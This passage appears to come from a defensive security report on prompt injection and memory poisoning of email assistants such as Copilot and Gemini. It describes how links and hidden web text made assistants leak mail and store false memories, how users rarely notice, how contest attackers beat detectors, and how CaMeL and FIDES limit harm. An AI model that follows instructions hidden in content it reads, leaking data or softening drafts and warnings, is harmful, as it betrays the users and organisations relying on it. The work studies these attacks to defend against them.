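Varonis found another pair of flaws involving memory and leaks, in Microsoft Copilot Personal. *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link that opened Copilot and immediately ran the attacker's request. The request could search any mail, files or calendar the victim had connected to Copilot, including a Gmail account. Copilot then sent the result out by opening a web address that contained it, using the same tool it uses to read web pages for users. Closing the browser tab did not stop the process.

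In one test, the attack sent out the address of the last person who had emailed the victim. Varonis also had Copilot retrieve the full text of emails, including one containing a password. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026), a notice from the national computer emergency team, lists only the consumer edition as affected, although Varonis presents CoSnitch as a threat to businesses. The purchasing manager's work mail would have been at risk only if she had connected it to a personal Copilot account.

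An attack using the memory flaw began when the victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page made Copilot store a false memory while it produced a normal summary. The memory was saved in the account's preferences, so it remained after the victim changed passwords or signed out of every device. In one of Varonis's examples, a stored instruction made Copilot describe a known software flaw as harmless. A similar instruction could suppress a warning in a summary of the manager's mail.

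In its tests, Varonis planted the memory through a web page and leaked the data through a link, but did not combine the two flaws in one attack. PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)* also describes the memory attack as a separate route. Varonis writes that the link could have planted a memory too, and that a planted memory could have contained an instruction for Copilot to forward its output, so a lasting leak seems possible.

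Microsoft scored CoSnitch at 8.8 and labelled it critical. The attack still required a click, but it scored higher than SearchLeak's 6.5 entirely because Microsoft rated the possible harm to integrity and availability as high, in addition to the harm to confidentiality. Neither Microsoft nor Varonis knew of any real attacks.

### The cases compared

The table lists the parts of Copirate 365 and CoSnitch separately because the leak and the false memory did not always have the same entry point.

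| Case | Entry point | What the user did | Data exposed | What persisted | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Asked Copilot about a subject in the email | Information in the model's input | The email, until someone deleted it | Microsoft, by 11 June 2025 |
| Gemini calendar attack | Calendar invitation | Asked about the day's schedule | Private meetings | The invitation and the new event, until someone deleted them | Google, by January 2026 |
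| Copirate 365, single leak | Shared document | Typed a greeting to Copilot | An email; other data the user could open was within reach | The document, but no false memory | Microsoft, 5 March 2026 |
| Copirate 365, with memory | Uploaded document | Asked for a summary and answered a question | Passwords and codes entered in later chats | A false memory | Microsoft, December 2025 for the memory and March 2026 for the leak |
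| SearchLeak | Link | Clicked once | A subject line; mail, meetings and files were within reach | Nothing | Microsoft, by 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, leak | Link | Clicked once | Connected mail, files and calendar | Nothing | Microsoft, 18 August 2026 |
| CoSnitch, memory | Web page | Asked for a summary | None in the demonstration | A false memory | Microsoft, 18 August 2026 |

SearchLeak and the CoSnitch link are not poisoning in the strict sense, because they left nothing behind to change the assistant's later behaviour. The two memory attacks clearly are. EchoLeak and the Gemini attack fall in between, because both planted text that the assistant could retrieve again, but the published accounts describe a single leak from each.

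In every case the user took some action, though it was usually ordinary work. Advice to be careful with links might have prevented SearchLeak and the CoSnitch leak, but it would not have helped a manager who asked about her schedule or wanted a summary of a document.

Microsoft and Google fixed the flaws on their own servers, which protected every customer at once, but customers could not fix the flaws themselves while they waited. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak after Aim reported it, 140 days to fix Rehberger's leak and about eight months to fix CoSnitch, which Varonis reported in December 2025. Microsoft's notice on CoSnitch credits two people besides the Varonis researcher, one of them a Microsoft employee. If they found the flaw independently, an attacker could also have found it during those months.

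A fix may also leave earlier damage in place. Rehberger thinks Microsoft fixed the memory flaw in December 2025 partly by blocking malicious content before Copilot could store it. This would not delete false memories Copilot had already saved. Unless Microsoft removed them separately, an instruction planted in November could have kept sending out passwords until the company closed the outlet in March.

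## Whether the user or the organisation would notice

An attack on an email assistant can be invisible to one person and obvious to another. Neither the sender nor the recipient sees a hidden copy like those postmark-mcp added, but it appears in the mail server's delivery log. An attack is covert to an observer if what that person normally sees looks about as suspicious with the attack as without it. The definition is limited to what people normally see because many users could find a false memory if they looked for one. Zhang and colleagues assumed in their memory tests that users do not look.

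### What each observer could see

The manager, the recipient or an administrator might notice an attack on the manager's mail. The manager might read a draft before sending it, or read only the assistant's summary. The recipient sees the message that arrives, and the administrator can check the logs.

| Harm | User who reads the draft | User who reads only a summary | Recipient | Administrator with logs |
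|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered tone | The softer wording, but no firmer version to compare it with | An accurate account of the terms | The softer wording, which seems to be the manager's own | An ordinary sent message |
| Hidden or false warning | Nothing, unless the draft contradicts something she knows | A fluent summary with a line missing or added | A reply that ignores the warning, if a colleague wrote it | The original warning, and any inbox rule that moved it |
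| Redirected message or payment | A wrong address or account number, but not a copy that a connector adds later | A report that the message went out | An ordinary message, or none at all | A wrong or extra address or a forwarding rule, but not a wrong account number |
| Leaked data | An ordinary draft | Usually an ordinary answer, perhaps with an odd image or link | Nothing, because there may be no message | A request to an outside server, if the firm records web traffic |

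A supplier who receives a softened email is unlikely to reveal the change, because they never saw the firmer version and may benefit from the softer one. A colleague whose warning was hidden is more likely to reveal the problem. If a man in accounts asks a manager not to approve new bank details and she approves them an hour later, he will probably phone her, because he knows what he wrote.

Administrators can see from a log that the assistant read a thread and wrote a summary, but the entry looks the same whether or not the summary includes a security warning from the thread. To find the omission, someone would have to keep the summary and compare it with the thread. Web traffic records may also fail to reveal a data leak. In EchoLeak, the firm's own records would have shown only a request to a Microsoft service.

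Logs can also have gaps. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a fault that omitted the name of a file Copilot had used from the audit record. Datadog Security Labs found that certain changes to agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, were not logged, although Microsoft had documented that they would be. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would log administrators' changes to Copilot agents by default from late October of that year. An investigator who finds no entry for an earlier date should therefore check whether the software was recording such events then.

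### How often people check

Most people say they check what an AI tells them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of a representative sample of 1,503 American adults. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said always, and 24% said rarely or never. The survey covered every use of generative AI, including entertainment, so it is only a rough guide to behaviour at work.

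About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. A summary that omits one line gives these people no reason to check. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when the output's only errors are hard to detect.

People did much worse in an experiment than such answers suggest. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use secretly compromised AI agents for everyday and professional tasks. In the email task, participants reviewed and answered messages in a simulated mailbox. A malicious email made the agent send a reply containing private information and then delete the evidence. After finishing all their tasks, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual, and the researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

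In the email task, 9.3% of participants who saw only a general disclaimer at the start noticed something, compared with 15% of those whose work was interrupted by an alert. Across all nine tasks, 8.6% of the disclaimer group noticed something, and only 2.7% correctly described the attack. Yet 75.9% of participants had said beforehand that they often checked AI output. About 8% noticed an attack, whether they had rated themselves as checking more or less often.

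These percentages need some caution because every participant worked with compromised agents, so the study cannot show how many would have answered "unsure" after working with an uncompromised one. The paper also reports inconsistent group sizes, with about 100 people for each type of warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, which makes the gap between 9.3% and 15% hard to interpret. The participants were recruited through a research website and had nothing of their own at stake. A manager responsible for a 400,000 contract might check more carefully, although she would also have more email to get through.

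### What people change in a draft

The most detailed records of how people treat AI drafts come from hospitals, where software drafts replies to patients' messages and logs record what staff do with them. At a New York health system, 75 professionals used the drafts 19.4% of the time, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). This is far below Google's 70% for Help me write, but the hospital's software drafted a reply to every message, including the many that nobody answered. In live trials, the drafts nearly always needed editing before clinicians could send them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

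A user may edit a draft and still leave its altered tone in place. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* prints three drafts beside the replies physicians sent. In one case, the physician kept the opening paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the next. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* concludes from these examples that physicians kept the pleasantries and edited the substance, even though some complained that the drafts sounded too nice. If the manager edits in the same way, she will correct a wrong price but leave "We were hoping you might look at our offer" as it is.

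Three examples are too few to show how common this is, and some people do change the style. One worker interviewed for *Context Collapse* (2026) always adjusts the AI's final text before using it.

The manager might instead ask the assistant to make the draft firmer. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with editing by hand, in a study of nine eye doctors who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Instructing the model took less effort but introduced errors. A poisoned assistant that had softened the draft would also write the correction.

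Human review is good at removing visible mistakes. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. Omissions may be harder to find, according to the paper, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) offers a hint of this in real messages. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so the clinicians seem to have rejected many of the bad ones. But drafts that failed to refer a patient for more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common among those they used than among those they discarded. Clinicians used only 132 drafts, so the difference amounts to one or two messages, too few to prove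 a pattern.

### Whether people trust the summary more than the email

The manager can't do any of this review without opening the message. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a field study of Copilot, found that workers opened fewer emails individually, and attributes this to Copilot summarising threads for them. That is plausible, but the finding doesn't show that workers would trust a summary over the email itself.

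Permiso makes the stronger claim that users are more likely to trust a Copilot summary than the email it summarises. Like Ahmeti's remark about the false alert, this is an impression unsupported by user data. Some survey evidence suggests that trust in summaries is not universal. Kelley and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that 46% of the Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results did not trust them.

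The closest experiment supports a narrower claim. In *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection* (Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2025), 295 people classified two unwanted and two legitimate emails in a copy of Gmail. About half could also ask a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. Depending on the email, 81% to 89% of the chatbot group agreed with its answers, but the group as a whole classified the emails no better than people without it (70.8% correct against 72.5%).

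The chatbot did affect the reasons people gave. One email was a fake request from Netflix to verify an account, and almost everyone in both groups recognised it as a fraud. Among people who worked alone, 90% mentioned the sender's address and 76% the link, compared with 45% and 32% in the chatbot group. More people in the chatbot group mentioned the content and the request for information. Morales Flores and colleagues suggest that people had handed part of the work to the chatbot. If the manager does the same, she may stop looking at the details that would expose a false summary.

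The study was also meant to show what happens when the assistant is wrong, but its results on this point are hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 had classified a fraudulent job offer as legitimate before the experiment. During the experiment, 88.6% of the chatbot group agreed with the chatbot about this email, yet 96.8% correctly classified it as spam. The chatbot probably gave many of them the right answer this time, in which case they had no error to reject.

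*Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (2025) tested bad advice more directly on 489 people. Advice about the specific email helped them more than general tips did, but mistakes in the advice could make them worse at recognising phishing. So people sometimes follow an assistant that is wrong, even with the email in front of them.

To test Permiso's claim, researchers would have to show one group a false warning at the bottom of an email and another group the same warning in a summary, then count how many people in each group call the number. None of these experiments did that. Their results fit the claim, but they also fit the weaker claim that people use whatever advice they are given and sometimes fail to check it.

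### Looking for a change of tone in the prices

If the manager cannot tell that her drafts have become softer, her firm could look for the effect in what it pays. Suppose the altered tone raises prices by 3% on average, and prices normally vary around their expected level with a standard deviation of 10%. The firm compares the average price before and after the attack began. The number of negotiations it needs in each period is:

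$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 10^2}{3^2} \approx 175$$

- $\delta$ is the shift the firm wants to detect, 3%.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of prices, 10%.
- $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a significance level of 5%, which means that the test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed.
- $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.84 for a power of 80%, which means that the test misses a real shift of this size one time in five.

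A manager who completes 25 negotiations a year would need seven years of prices from before the attack and seven from after it. The formula also assumes that the negotiations are independent, that prices vary equally in both periods, that the firm knows when the attack began, and that nothing else affected prices in the meantime. The last two assumptions are the least realistic. If the supplier's costs rose by 3% in the same year, a firm relying on the test would wrongly attribute the resulting price increase to the assistant.

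Halving the average price shift quadruples the number of negotiations the firm needs to detect it. In the earlier example, the soft tone raised the price only one time in six, so the average shift is 0.5% and the firm needs about 6,280 negotiations in each period.

If the firm compared each price with a market index for the same goods and reduced the standard deviation to 4%, 28 negotiations in each period would be enough to detect the full 3%. A large purchasing department could reach that number if the attack affected all its suppliers, but it would still take decades if the attack affected only one supplier and one renewal a year.

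### Testing the assistant itself

The firm can learn much more by testing the assistant than by studying its own prices, because the assistant can write hundreds of drafts in an afternoon. The tests need a copy of the manager's mailbox and the assistant's memory. An empty test account would not contain the false preference that someone planted in March, and testing on her live account could create new false memories.

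The firm gives the supplier's offer and the manager's request to the copy of her assistant and to a clean one that runs on the same model but has no memories or old mail. It repeats each run because a model's wording varies. If her assistant accepts the 5% rise in 15 drafts out of 20 and the clean one never does, the cause is probably something her assistant has stored or retrieved. It may still be innocent, because she may have told it to accept small rises, so the firm then looks through the assistant's memories.

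This comparison does not work if both assistants have the same fault. A backdoor in the model affects the fresh assistant too, and instructions hidden in the test email may also affect both. A different company's model would avoid a shared backdoor, but two models write differently even without tampering, so a difference in their replies would not be clear evidence of it. If the firm does not know the backdoor's trigger, it does not know which email to test. Both assistants will write the same sensible reply to an offer that does not contain the trigger.

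The security team can test for hidden warnings by planting known alerts in the mailbox and checking whether the assistant's summaries report them. If the assistant reports all 30 of 30 planted alerts, the team can be fairly confident that it omits fewer than 10% of such alerts, because an assistant that omitted 10% would pass this test only about 4% of the time.

That confidence extends only to alerts like the planted ones. If the firm has 200 suppliers and the attacker wants to hide warnings about one of them, 30 alerts about different suppliers have a 15% chance of including that one. Even planting an alert about every supplier could miss the problem, because the assistant might suppress only warnings about bank details, and only when it summarises mail in the background. With five kinds of warning and two kinds of run, there are 2,000 combinations to test, and a model that omits the alert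 only half the time could still pass a single test of the right combination.

The firm can adapt Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's name-swapping detector to email by changing the supplier's name throughout a thread and checking whether the replies become meeker. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) uses a similar design to study how assistants respond to malicious emails. Its paired scenarios differ only in a clause that falsely claims authorisation, and its malicious and harmless emails use the same vocabulary so that no single word reveals which is which.

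The formula used for prices also gives the number of drafts needed. If a rater scores firmness from 0 to 100, scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the firm wants to detect a difference of 5 points, it needs 63 drafts for each name. Testing all 200 suppliers would take 12,600 drafts, which software can produce and score. But at a significance level of 5%, about ten unaffected names would fail by chance, so the firm would have to retest every name that failed, using new drafts.

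A name can also change the draft for a legitimate reason, because the assistant can retrieve old correspondence with that supplier and copy its friendlier style. To distinguish this from a backdoor, the firm can repeat the comparison without giving the assistant access to old mail, though this would also remove any poisoned email that caused the difference. Like the original detector, the comparison misses any trigger that is not on the list of names.

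### What the lack of reported cases can show

Researchers have found many vulnerable assistants. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes reporting weaknesses to 67 suppliers of email agents. Of these, 22 acknowledged the weaknesses, and the reports led to 16 CVE numbers. All of this work used the researchers' own accounts and invented mail, so it shows that the attacks are feasible but not that anyone has suffered one.

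Some people infer from the small number of public cases that the risk is low. The inference works only if attacks would usually become public. For that to happen, someone has to notice the attack, recognise it as an attack on the assistant and then report it. The chance that $k$ independent attacks produce no public report at all is:

$$P(\text{no report}) = (1 - r)^k$$

Here $r$ is the chance that any one attack leads to a report. Nobody has measured it for email assistants. Suppose, for illustration, that 2.7% of victims identify the attack, the rate Li and colleagues found among people who saw only a disclaimer, and that one in ten of those makes it public. Then $r$ is 0.27%, and 100 attacks would produce no reports 76% of the time. It would take about 1,100 attacks to bring that chance down to 5%, where having no reports would be surprising.

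Companies may also have reasons to keep quiet. The fault in Copilot's audit records became public because Zack Korman, the researcher who reported it to Microsoft, wrote about it. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Microsoft told neither the affected customers nor the public, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* records that the company reportedly chose not to notify customers. This was a fault rather than an attack, but a firm relying on public notices would not have known its logs might be incomplete.

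The absence of reports can only lower an estimate of how many attacks have happened, however slightly, because it is certain if there have been no attacks and less likely if there have been any. On the figures above, someone who thought that no attacks and 100 attacks were equally likely should reduce the chance of 100 attacks from 50% to 43%. Any argument that attacks are common has to rest on other evidence, such as the promotional prompts that Microsoft counted in real email traffic.

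The lack of public reports is weaker evidence against softened drafts than against stolen payments. When a payment goes to the wrong account, the supplier asks for its money within weeks and somebody investigates. If half of such thefts became public, ten thefts would almost certainly produce at least one report. But the firm might blame ordinary email fraud and never examine the assistant that supplied the account number.

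## What defences prevent, and what they miss

Users rarely notice that an assistant is compromised, so most defences are designed to stop an attack earlier or to limit the damage. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. A spam filter is probabilistic because it misses some spam. Removing an assistant's permission to send email is deterministic because the assistant then cannot send email, whatever the model writes.

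Five kinds of defence could protect the purchasing manager. Her firm can filter incoming mail to keep malicious messages from reaching the assistant. The model's developer can train it to ignore instructions embedded in emails. The assistant's designers can separate trusted from untrusted data, so that the model that decides what to do never reads the supplier's text. The firm can also limit the assistant's permissions and outbound connections, and require a person to approve each action.

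| Defence | Altered tone | Hidden or false warning | Redirected message or payment | Leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering incoming mail | Stops emails it recognises, but a false preference can look like ordinary business | Stops emails it recognises, but a false alarm can remove a real warning | Stops emails it recognises, but not a malicious connector | Stops emails it recognises, but not a malicious web page or connector |
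| Training the model | Lowers the risk from emails, but not from a backdoor | Lowers the risk from emails, but not from a backdoor | Lowers the risk from emails, but not from a connector | Lowers the risk from emails, but not from a connector |
| Separating data by design | Limited, because a draft usually depends on the supplier's text | Limited for summaries, but can stop a new inbox rule | Can guarantee the recipient, but not an account number copied from an email | Can block it, if the rules cover every way out |
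| Limiting permissions and connections | None | Can stop misfiling, but not a false summary | Can block unknown recipients and forwarding rules, but not a wrong account number | Can block it, if the limits cover every way out |
| Human approval | Weak, because the draft looks normal | None for a summary | Good for a visible wrong address, weak for an account number, none for a copy added later | Good if the data is in a visible message, none if it leaves through an image |

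### Screening email before delivery

In July 2026 Microsoft began a public preview of a prompt injection filter in Defender for Office 365, its email security product. Microsoft scheduled the general release for early September and later moved it to early October, according to its customer notice *MC1422060* (2026). The filter is on by default for organisations with a Plan 2 or E5 licence.

According to O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026), the filter examines the subject, the visible and hidden text, and any earlier messages quoted in the thread. It decodes disguised passages, then combines a language model's classification with signals Defender already uses against spam and phishing. Defender treats a suspected injection as high-confidence phishing and puts the email in quarantine, where neither the manager nor her assistant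 can read it. By default, it deletes the email after 15 days unless an administrator releases it.

A filter that scans emails before delivery could prevent any of the four harms. However, Microsoft says its filter targets attacks designed to steal information, discover an assistant's tools or expose its standing rules. A supplier's email claiming that the manager accepts price rises of up to 5% does none of these things. Microsoft's notice gives no detection or false-alarm rate, so customers cannot tell from it how many such emails the filter would catch.

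Licensing can leave another gap. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that Copilot can read any shared mailbox the user has access to, such as one for invoices. It argues that a firm should therefore license every shared mailbox that receives outside mail, because an attacker could otherwise reach the user's assistant through an unlicensed one.

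### A hundred false alarms for each attack

Any filter for rare attacks produces more false alarms than its accuracy suggests. Suppose 1 message in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter detects 99% of malicious messages but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The chance that a flagged message is malicious is:

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.98\%$$

The filter flags about 100 harmless messages for each malicious one. A firm that receives 10,000 emails a day would have ten false alarms daily and one attack every ten days. If the filter quarantines everything it flags, some harmless messages it holds will be suppliers' offers with deadlines, or colleagues' warnings about suspicious emails. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half of the flagged messages to be malicious.

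Microsoft (2026) describes a version of this problem that arose while it was developing the Defender filter. A search rule for invisible characters, which attackers can use to hide instructions, kept flagging emails that contained the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded these emojis, most of the remaining hits were harmless, such as messages from security researchers testing the technique.

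On 9 February 2026 the number of hits rose from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. Microsoft examined a sample and found phishing emails about business loans. The senders were using the characters to evade ordinary email filters, and none of the sampled messages contained instructions for an AI. The emails were harmful, but anyone who counted the hits as prompt injections would have greatly overestimated how common prompt injection was.

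A firm can keep all outside mail away from the assistant instead of classifying each email. In *MC1301714* (2026), Microsoft announced a setting that prevents Copilot from summarising messages from other organisations or using them in its answers. It is off by default. The preview began in June 2026, and Microsoft has postponed the general release to June 2027.

*DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) tested the setting and found that a blocked message stayed in the inbox but Copilot could not find it. The block also covers messages that arrived before the firm turned it on, so it would stop the assistant from retrieving the supplier's March email in June. Because external email can also contain useful information, Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the block only to likely targets, such as executives.

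The setting identifies outside mail by the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, so an outside email that a colleague forwarded would probably count as internal. The announcement covers emails and does not mention memories, so the assistant might also keep using a false preference it had already saved.

### Google's layers

Google combines several defences at different stages of a request. According to Google (2025), classifiers look for malicious instructions in the content that Gemini retrieves, and the software instructs the model to keep to the user's task. The software then removes suspicious links from the answer, asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, and notifies the user when it has blocked something.

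These layers cover different harms. Removing a link from a Gmail summary can prevent phishing or a leak, but it would not have affected the false password warning that Figueroa described a month later. That warning gave a phone number instead of a link, so the earlier layers would have had to catch it.

A safeguard could itself hide a colleague's warning, and the notification only partly addresses that risk. Google says Gemini may notify the user that the content has security risks, but the manager would not learn from such a general notice what her colleague had written.

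Google's specialists also stage attacks on its products, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly does the same to Gemini. In April 2026 Google wrote that a company cannot solve indirect prompt injection once and then stop working on it.

### The LLMail-Inject challenge

The largest public test of email defences was a contest that Microsoft and several partners ran between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 different attack emails.

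Each participant wrote an email to a simulated user whose assistant could read and send mail. The user then asked the assistant an ordinary question. To succeed, the participant's email had to reach the model, get past the defence and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. In some versions the assistant summarised the latest two or ten emails, and in others it had to find the participant's email in a search. In the hardest version, the participant also had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from another email.

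The organisers tested four defences separately and together:

- A text classifier, Microsoft's Prompt Shield, looked for signs of an injection in the email.
- TaskTracker compared the model's internal activity before and after it read the emails, to detect a change of task.
- A judge, which was another language model, decided whether the email contained an injection.
- Spotlighting marked the outside text and told the model not to follow instructions in it.

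Participants knew how the defences worked and learned after each attempt which conditions they had met. The table combines measurements from the contest's first phase with a later false-alarm test on 1,000 emails from the Enron archive.

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded at the hardest version | Average attempts before a team's first success | Attacks detected in a later replay | False alarms on Enron emails |
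|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60–68% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported | Does not detect | Does not detect |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76–95% | 4–5.7% |
| Judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5% |
| All together | 17% | Not reported | 99.8% | 10% |

The success rates are for GPT-4o mini, one of the contest's two models. The averages cover every version of the task but include only the teams that succeeded. The replay and the Enron test may have used different thresholds for some detectors, so the last two columns do not show exactly what false-alarm rate came with each detection rate.

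Stacking the defences made attacks much harder, but it would raise too many false alarms for a working mailbox. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the firm in the earlier example would flag 1,000 harmless emails a day. The text classifier raised no false alarms, but its true rate may not be zero. A filter with a true rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 1,000 emails, and that rate would produce 300 false alarms for each malicious message.

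The attacks that the detectors caught were more effective than those they missed. In the first phase, the assistant tried to send an email in about 19% of the submissions that a detector flagged, but in only 4% of the rest. Disguising an instruction well enough to pass as ordinary mail also makes the model less likely to follow it. Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded completely.

The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase, in which nobody defeated the full set protecting GPT-4o mini. They had made six changes at once, including altering the classifier and the judge's instructions and adding a list of blocked attacks, so the result does not show which change helped. Adaptive attackers, who keep adjusting their attempts to the defence they face, have defeated many published defences that did well in their designers' own tests.

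A detector's overall score can also mislead. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five methods that, like TaskTracker, look for injections in a model's internal activity. They measured each method by the chance that it gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On one model, two of the methods had nearly the same overall score, 0.793 for PIShield and 0.794 for Attention Tracker.

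PIShield scored 0.898 on attacks that the model resisted but only 0.637 on those that worked. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention moves away from the user's request, did the opposite, scoring 0.691 on failed attacks and 0.949 on successful ones. A firm that chose a detector by its overall score could therefore buy one that mostly detects attacks the model would have resisted anyway. Both methods need access to the model's internal workings, which a Copilot customer does not have.

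### Training models to ignore instructions

Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest attacks on models that had not been in the contest to see how well they resist embedded instructions. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting. They succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

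GPT-5 and SecAlign had done far better on older tests built from a few fixed templates. In those tests, attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and less than 5% of the time against SecAlign. People wrote the contest emails, many of which resembled ordinary work messages.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attack emails based on the methods that had worked in the contest. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and 10 on GPT-5.2 (2%). The generator did not learn from its failures, so a persistent attacker might do better. Even a 2% rate could matter if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each of 50 emails had an independent 2% chance, at least one would succeed with a probability of:

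$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

Developers report their own injection tests in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. A rate from these tests means little unless readers know how many attempts the attacker had, which tools the model could use, and whether filters outside the model were on. The figures above count only unauthorised emails, so they do not show how often a model would soften a draft or omit a warning.

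### Separating trusted from untrusted data

Designers can also assume that the model will sometimes follow malicious instructions, and build the software so that this does little harm. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that takes this approach.

Suppose the manager asks her assistant to find the price in the supplier's latest offer and email it to the finance director. The offer contains hidden instructions to send her ceiling price to the supplier. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

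1. A planning model reads only the manager's request. It writes a short program that fetches the offer, extracts the price, looks up the finance director's address and sends the email.
2. A separate model reads the offer. This model has no tools, so it can only return a value, such as 412,000.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it.
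4. Before sending the email, the software checks the firm's rules. For example, the address must come from the firm's directory, and the recipient must have permission to read the contents.

The hidden instructions cannot add a step, because the planning model finished writing the program before any part of the system read the offer. Even if the instructions mislead the separate model, it cannot search for the ceiling price or send anything.

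In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks for AI agents, with its security guarantees in force. An agent without the defence completed 84%. The guarantees depend on the firm's rules. If a rule allowed email to any address in an old thread, an attacker who had written in that thread would be an approved recipient.

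CaMeL's fixed program suits a request whose steps are clear in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that can choose each step after the previous one returns its result. FIDES uses information-flow control, an older security technique that attaches labels to data and tracks them through a program. Microsoft presents FIDES as a deterministic defence.

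For the same task, FIDES would fetch the offer and label it as untrusted. It could store the text under a name and give the planning model only that name, so the hidden instructions would not reach that model. An isolated model would extract the price, and FIDES could require its answer to be a number. Before sending the email, the software would compare the labels with the firm's rules.

Labels follow data when the software combines it. If $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read $x$, a draft based on both the supplier's offer and the manager's internal email about her limit has the label:

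$$R(\text{draft}) = R(\text{offer}) \cap R(\text{limit})$$

The manager, the finance director and the supplier may read the offer, but only the manager and the finance director may read about the limit. So only those two may read the draft. The software would allow an email to the finance director and block one to the supplier.

This rule also blocks some legitimate work. The manager may want the assistant to consider her limit of 430,000 when it drafts a counteroffer of 400,000. The reply would not mention the limit, but the reply's label would still block it from being sent to the supplier. She would have to approve an exception, and frequent exceptions would weaken the protection. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed a broad range of AgentDojo tasks with security guarantees, so these conflicts do not rule out the approach.

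### Why a safe action can contain a biased summary

Suppose the manager asks only for a summary of the thread. Hidden text in the supplier's offer makes the assistant describe the bank account query as settled. The assistant has taken only the actions needed for a summary and has sent no private data to anyone new, so every check on its actions passes.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not prevent an attack that only changes what a summary says. It also does not prevent the isolated model from extracting the wrong price. A rule that the answer must be a number would block a sentence of instructions, but it would accept 421,000 when the correct price is 412,000.

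*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a defence that has the model specify what data it needs from each tool and in what format, then passes on only the data that fits. An instruction hidden in a contact's notes would not get through if the assistant needed only an email address. The best versions reduced the average success rate of three standard attacks to below 1% on the AgentDojo benchmark.

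Summarising an email requires its whole text, so extraction may leave the hidden instructions in place. For such cases, Yu and colleagues give the text to a model and check whether it triggers an action. If it does, they remove the part responsible or reject the text; otherwise, they treat it as safe. The supplier's false statement about the bank account would pass this check, because it affects only the wording of the summary.

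Designers could limit this problem by having the model summarise each sender's messages separately. The supplier's hidden text would then not be in the model's input when it summarised the colleague's warning. The supplier could still misrepresent its own offer, and the model might miss connections between messages, such as that the warning concerns the account in the offer.

A similar separation could stop text in the offer from changing a draft's tone. The drafting model would receive the price, quantity, deadline and the manager's chosen style, but none of the supplier's sentences. The model would still follow a false style preference in its memory, and the supplier's name could still trigger a backdoor.

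### Permissions, outlets and approval

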